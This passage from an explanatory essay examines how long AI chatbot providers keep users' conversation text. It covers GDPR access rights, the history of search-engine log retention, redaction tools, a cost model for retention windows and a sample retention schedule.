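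People in the EU have a broader right under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask any organisation whether it holds personal data about them and, if so, to demand a copy. The organisation must also explain why it holds the data, who has received it, and how long it expects to keep it. It normally has a month to reply. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that personal data includes an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as well as the answers themselves. A classifier's judgement of someone's prompts looks similar to those comments, although a provider might argue that disclosing its scores would help people evade its checks.

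The same court held in 2023 that a bank customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, but generally not which employees had done so. If a court applied this ruling to chatbots, the library visitor could ask whether and why a reviewer had opened her conversation about her sister, and the answer would tell her much more than any export does.

The right is much weaker when a log isn't tied to a name. The library's access log contains her search for insomnia with a network address, which can be personal data if the library has a legal way to find out whose it was. But the library may be unable to tell which lines are hers, and under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation doesn't have to collect more information about people just to answer their requests. She can supply details herself, such as her network address and the time of her visit, but if other people share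 the connection, the library would risk giving her somebody else's searches.

AI providers face the same difficulty with text they have separated from accounts. Once Google has disconnected a chat from its user's account for review, for example, it may be unable to find the chat and give her a copy. An organisation shouldn't link everything to names just to make access easier, because that would make a leak worse. Still, a stranger could recognise a user from text that she can no longer claim as hers, as AOL's customers discovered.

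The visitor's sister has an even harder task. She may have a right to a copy of the letter from her doctor, because it is about her. But she has no account for the provider to look under, and searching everyone's chats for her name would intrude on other people and turn up others with the same name. She would have little chance of finding the chat unless she already knew about it. A copy could also reveal what the visitor had written about her.

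All this weakens the claim that providers keep text for the benefit of users. The claim is true of the saved history, which users can open, download and delete. It may also be true of some records they can't see, since a log that reveals a stolen key protects the key's owner. But a user whose account is closed after a false alarm may also lose her history, while the provider keeps the flagged text for two years. Only the provider could then read the record she would need to argue her case.

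An access request may help a user if the provider still has the text when it gets to the request. Providers have a month to reply, which is about as long as many safety logs are kept. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an organisation with a short retention period must make sure it doesn't delete the data while it is handling the request.

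## Choosing what to keep, for how long and in what form

Between 2007 and 2010, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft shortened how long they kept searches in identifiable form, largely because European regulators pressed them to. Yahoo went back to a longer period in 2011. Their experience gives a little evidence of what a company loses by keeping identifiable searches for less time.

### Search logs from 2007 to 2011

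Google used to keep each search "for as long as it was useful", along with the user's network address and cookie details. (A cookie is a small file, often containing an identifier, that a site stores in the visitor's browser.) In March 2007, two Google lawyers, Fleischer and Wong (2007), announced in *Taking steps to further improve our privacy practices* that the company would anonymise its server logs after a limited time. According to The Register (2008), Google first planned to do this after 18 to 24 months, then settled on 18 after several more weeks of pressure from the EU.

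Much of the pressure came from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group of the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion on data protection issues related to search engines* (April 2008) found no basis for keeping personal search data beyond six months. It added that if the leading companies could shorten their retention periods, the old ones had probably been longer than necessary.

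In September Google cut its retention period for network addresses to nine months. Google's *Another step to protect user privacy* (2008) mentions that privacy officials had raised the danger of lawsuits like Viacom's against YouTube. Google also argued that each further cut would add less privacy and lose more useful data. The Article 29 Working Party's *Google* (2008) complains that the company gave no justification for keeping the addresses longer than six months and had not improved its anonymisation.

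Yahoo went further that December and cut its period from 13 months to 90 days, except for raw data needed to combat fraud and security threats, which it kept for six months (Los Angeles Times, *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy*, 2008). Microsoft at first offered to come down to six months only if its rivals did the same. When regulators met the companies in February 2009, some companies asked for a common standard because they feared that a rival who kept more data would have an unfair advantage (Article 29 Working Party, 2009). Microsoft adopted the six-month period in January 2010 without Google (ITPro, *Microsoft cuts search data retention to six months*).

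These cuts mostly removed identifying details and kept the searches. Google's original method changed some of the bits in each network address. The regulators noted that some search engines dropped only the last of the address's four numbers, which leaves 254 possible addresses. Microsoft promised to delete the whole address after six months but to keep the cookie identifier for 18 months, so one person's searches would still share an identifier for a year after the address was deleted. Reporters had been able to find Thelma Arnold in AOL's file because her searches shared an identifier.

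In April 2011 Yahoo announced that it would keep search records for 18 months instead of 90 days. Anne Toth, the executive who had presented the 90-day limit as a way to win users' trust, now said that "the competitive landscape has changed". Yahoo's share of American searches had fallen from 20% to 16% since late 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to keep records of users’ search engine queries* (2011). The company wanted more data for personalised services and said it was moving closer to "the competitive norm across the industry", according to Help Net Security's *Yahoo! backtracks on data retention policy decision*.

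The fall in Yahoo's share counts against the regulators' prediction that a shorter retention period would be a significant competitive advantage. It doesn't show that short retention hurt Yahoo, since a search engine can lose users for many other reasons. CDT's *Yahoo! Data Retention* concluded that companies would not keep to voluntary limits they believed were losing them business, and asked Congress for a privacy law.

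### Whether search results got worse

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tested whether these changes made searches less accurate. They couldn't see anyone's results, so they used repeat searches as a sign of failure. If people leave Bing and go straight to another search page, Bing probably didn't give them what they wanted. The researchers had weekly figures on where British users went after visiting Google, Yahoo or Bing, and counted the share of clicks that went to search sites. For each policy change they calculated:

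(change at the search engine with the new policy) − (change at the other engines over the same weeks)

The second bracket accounts for anything that affected all search engines at once, such as a holiday. After a cut in retention, a positive value would mean more repeat searches and so worse search results. These estimates are for the shortest comparison, two months, and their ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

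| Policy change | Estimated effect on clicks to a search site, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, from 18 months to 6 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| Yahoo, from 13 months to 3 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Yahoo, from 3 months to 18 | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

None of the effects differs reliably from zero, and the same is true over four and six months. Chiou and Tucker conclude that old search data gives a company less of an advantage than people often suppose. This may be because people want recent results, or because many searches are new. About 20% of the searches Google received each day had not appeared in the previous 90 days.

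The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The study can't rule out that Yahoo's cut led to about a quarter more repeat searches, because the top of the estimated range is 0.22 percentage points and the average search site in the data received 0.85% of clicks. The Bing estimate is much more precise, but both measurements may have been taken before the change. Microsoft had said it would take 12 to 18 months to put its new policy into effect, and the longest comparison was six months. Google, which served as a comparison, had announced its own cut three months before Yahoo's.

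Another difficulty in applying the result to AI is that Microsoft's new policy concerned network addresses, so its engineers could still learn from the text of old searches. An AI provider that deletes prompts after 30 days loses the text. But a model that has already trained on a conversation doesn't get worse when the provider deletes the conversation. The study is most useful against the general claim that a product will suffer unless the company keeps everything. Chiou and Tucker didn't test whether retention helps catch misuse, and they list fraud prevention among the benefits they left untested.

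### Legal limits and legal minimums

The GDPR ties retention to purpose and does not set a fixed number of days. Under its data minimisation principle, an organisation may process only the personal data that its stated purpose requires, and under storage limitation it may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. A provider therefore has to state a purpose before it can justify a retention period, and different purposes may justify different periods for the same text.

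The regulators' 2008 opinion shows how this works, although it was only advisory and applied an older law. The regulators assessed each of the search companies' reasons for keeping data. To improve spelling suggestions, a search engine may need to record that somebody who typed "Woodhouse" then chose "Wodehouse", but not who that person was. The regulators accepted that security could justify keeping personal data, provided the company showed why it needed the period it chose and didn't reuse the data to improve its service. They rejected storing data for new services "whose nature is as yet undecided", or solely in case the police or a court might ask for it.

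This makes it hard to justify keeping prompts just because they might turn out to be useful, so Fielding's case for complete logs holds only in part. A provider can name "detecting attacks spread over many requests" as a purpose without knowing which attack will come next, but it can't count uses it hasn't thought of yet as a purpose.

*Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a non-binding recommendation from CNIL, the French data protection authority, covers logs of who viewed, changed or deleted personal data in a system. It recommends keeping these logs for six months to a year, and accepts up to three years in most cases where an organisation needs them to deter its own staff from misusing sensitive data. It advises against copying the personal data itself into the log. If an organisation keeps the personal data in the system for less than six months, the log should contain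 only pseudonymous identifiers, or the organisation should automatically purge expired data from it.

An AI provider could follow this advice when its reviewers open chats. If a reviewer opened the library visitor's chat about her sister, the provider could record this under a reference number, keep the record for a year, and still delete the chat after 30 days. The visitor could later learn that someone had opened it, without the provider having to keep the doctor's letter.

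The EU's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring or built into regulated products but usually not ordinary chatbots. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. An amending law postponed them from August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

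Neither minimum is a general duty to store prompts. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs of events that help people trace how a system worked and notice risks. It names input data only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, and there only the input that led to a match. An event log for the visitor's chat might contain this:

`2026-12-05T10:14:32Z ref=8841 model=7.2 tokens_in=2140 tokens_out=610 flag=none reviewed=no`

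The line records that the service answered, which version of the model it used and that no classifier flagged anything, but it doesn't mention insomnia. Some systems would need to keep more. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, an investigator may need the application as well as the score, so the employer should keep a reference to the application and store the application itself separately, under its own rules.

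### The cost of one more day

A simple model helps to compare windows. As with the exposed databases, a store holds *m* × *w* messages, where *m* is the number that arrive each day and *w* is the window in days. Lengthening the window by one day adds *m* messages to the store for as long as the policy lasts. That is worth doing only while

*b* > *m* × (*p* × *h* + *s*)

where *b* is the yearly benefit of the extra day, *p* is the chance in a year that someone exposes the whole store, *h* is the average harm for each exposed message, and *s* is the cost of storing one message for a year.

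For *m*, take ChatGPT, whose users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*. The other figures are assumptions. Suppose a message and its answer take up 10 kilobytes (roughly 1,700 words of plain text), storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the chance of exposure is 1% a year, and the average harm is one cent. The average could be that low if one message in 10,000 did $100 worth of damage and the rest did none.

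| Window | Messages in the store | Size | Storage cost per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 days | 75 billion | 750 terabytes | $180,000 | $7.5 million |
| 365 days | 913 billion | 9,125 terabytes | $2.2 million | $91 million |

At these prices, one dollar would keep more than 400,000 messages for a year. Backups, search indexes and uploaded images might multiply the bill by ten, but a company of that size could still easily pay it, so storage cost will not stop a provider from keeping everything. The harm is about forty times larger, but most of it falls on users, so it may not appear in the provider's accounts.

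Each extra day of retention costs $256,000 a year, including $6,000 for storage. In the imaginary test described earlier, a program caught 25 attacks with seven days of text, 38 with 14 days and 40 with 30. If those are yearly figures, going from seven days to 14 costs about $1.8 million and catches 13 more attacks, at about $138,000 each. Going from 14 days to 30 costs $4.1 million and catches two more, at about $2 million each, which might be worthwhile for attacks on hospitals but wasteful for attempts at petty fraud.

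The answer depends heavily on guesses. If the average harm is a tenth of a cent, the second step costs about $250,000 per attack. The model also treats every message alike. But a year of one person's chats can identify her when a single day's would not, so *h* probably rises with the length of the window.

The expected harm is *p* × *m* × *w* × *h*, so halving the chance of exposure reduces it as much as halving the window, whatever the numbers are. A provider that needs a month of text for security can offset some of the risk by letting fewer people and programs access it, or by keeping it in a less dangerous form.

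### Less than the full text

Providers have several alternatives to keeping plain text, and each gives up a different kind of evidence.

| Form | What it can still show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | What the user and the model wrote | Nothing, so a leak exposes all of it |
| Redacted text | What people asked about and how the model answered | Names, numbers and passwords, including some that an investigator needs |
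| Safety labels | That a classifier gave a certain score at a certain time | Any way to check the score or apply a better classifier |
| Aggregates | How common a use is and whether it is growing | Individual cases and rare uses |
| Customer-held copy | Everything, if the customer keeps it and hands it over | The provider's own access, which matters if the customer is the culprit |
| Encrypted text whose key the provider later deletes | Everything until the deletion | Everything afterwards |

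Redaction is attractive because it seems to keep the useful part of a conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It finds eight kinds of private detail and replaces each with a label: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, account numbers, private web addresses, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI uses an adapted version in its own work.

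OpenAI (2026) reports in its model card that Privacy Filter found 98% of the private material in a large set of artificial texts, and that 94% of what it marked was private according to the original labels. It found only about 80% in artificial medical and legal questions. Training it on a tenth of that dataset raised this to 96%, so a provider can do much better by adapting the filter to its own users' text. OpenAI measured these rates by fragments of words, so they only roughly indicate the share of whole details the filter would catch. If a letter contained ten private details and the filter caught each one independently, it would catch all ten 82% of the time at a 98% rate and about 10% of the time at an 80% rate.

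The filter relies a good deal on context. It found 92% of the digits in a phone number when the sentence introduced it as somebody's home number, but 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses standing alone, the figure was 21%. The filter also missed about a third of the details in which people had spelled out digits as words or put odd spaces between characters. If a user says early in a chat that "marigold" will stand for her account number, the later the number appears, the less likely the filter is to recognise it. Results were weaker in Hausa, Bengali and Urdu than in English.

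Even if the filter worked perfectly, it would probably leave the insomnia and the divorce in the visitor's chat, as in the logs that OpenAI de-identified for the court, because OpenAI designed it to keep context that doesn't strongly point to one person. OpenAI therefore warns users not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

The same filter can make the text unfit for security work. An investigator tracing a stolen key needs the key, the network addresses the thief attacked and perhaps the victims' names, all of which the filter removes. Redacted text seems better suited to training and product research, where nobody should need to know who wrote what.

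Safety labels take up almost no space and reveal much less than the text they describe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Microsoft to delete full Search IP addresses after 6 months* pointed out that a search engine can work out a user's rough location immediately and doesn't need to keep the network address for that purpose. An AI provider can likewise score a prompt for signs of a cyberattack and discard the text. But a rough location is fairly easy to get right, whereas a classifier can mistake a novelist's murder scene for a real plan, and nobody can correct that mistake without the text.

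Aggregates, such as the number of people who asked about sleep this month, are safer still if the groups are large. A provider can use them to see that a new kind of misuse may be spreading, but not to decide which accounts to suspend. Having the customer hold the copies, as in the two monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026, works better for a bank than for a person using a free chatbot, who has nowhere to store them.

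A provider may have dozens of copies of a conversation in backups and on different machines, and finding them all is slow. If it encrypts each day's text under a separate key, it can make that day's text unreadable everywhere by destroying the key. To delete a single user's chats this way, it would need a key for each user or each conversation. The method fails if someone has copied the key, if a program wrote the plain text to a debugging log, or if a thief keeps the encrypted copy until somebody learns to break the encryption. A court can also order the provider not to destroy the key.

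### A sample schedule

The schedule below is one way to combine these forms. No standard version exists, and a report on a privacy workshop hosted by OpenAI (2026) describes a similar lack of standards for redaction and retention limits in general. The retention periods are judgements, and a provider should revise them as it learns more.

| Purpose | What the provider keeps | For how long | Who can reach it |
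|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Event log without text; full text only of requests that failed | 30 days for the log, 3 for the text | Engineers on duty |
| Misuse detection | Full text under a new key each day | 30 days for the most capable models, 7 for others; up to a year if flagged | Software, and reviewers after a flag |
| User history | Full text | Until the user deletes it, or a year after she last opened it | The user |
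| Training | Redacted text from users who have opted in | One year | Training staff, without account details |
| Legal duty | Only what a law or court order names | The period it sets | Legal staff |

The provider keeps a separate store for each purpose, because if engineers could search the misuse store whenever a program crashed, the three-day limit on debugging text would have no effect. When a classifier flags a conversation, the provider copies it to another store, encrypted with a different key. When that copy's retention period ends, the provider deletes the classifier's scores along with the text, so that no score remains without the text it was based on. If a user deletes a chat from her history, the misuse copy still expires on its original date, counted from the day she wrote the text. Deleting text more than a month old therefore removes the last readable copy, unless the text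 has been flagged, a legal duty covers it or she has opted in to training.

A safety team would object that a provider following this schedule must already know what to look for. With a seven-day retention window on older models, Anthropic could not use a newer model to review a year of customers' conversations, as it did with its contractors' conversations. Nearly all the misuse it found for its September threat report also involved those older models.

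The schedule addresses part of this serious objection, because once a classifier flags an account, the provider can keep the account's text from the previous week and any that follows. For misuse that nobody recognises at the time, the provider could keep a random 1% of requests for a year. If an attacker sent 300 requests, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one, though a single request might look innocent without the others. Keeping everything from a random 1% of accounts would preserve whole patterns but miss 99 attackers in 100. Both methods would also keep some harmless people's text for a year just because it was randomly selected.

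A privacy advocate would point out that nearly everyone whose text sits in the misuse store has done nothing suspicious, and that only a promise to delete it protects them. Yahoo abandoned its 90-day promise in little more than two years, and a court suspended OpenAI's 30-day promise in a two-page order. The advocate would prefer that a provider check each request as it arrives and store only what it flags. That would miss attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, which the advocate might reasonably accept for a model that can do little damage, but which is harder to accept for one that can break into a company's network in an afternoon.

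The advocate could also point out that a year of saved history contains far more text than a month of safety logs, so a shorter misuse window does little for a user who never deletes anything. Encrypting the history with a key kept only on her devices would help more, but she would lose her old chats if she lost those devices. To back its promise, a provider could write the windows into its contracts and apply any longer window only to text it receives after the change. Users would then know the terms before they typed, though a court could still override those terms.
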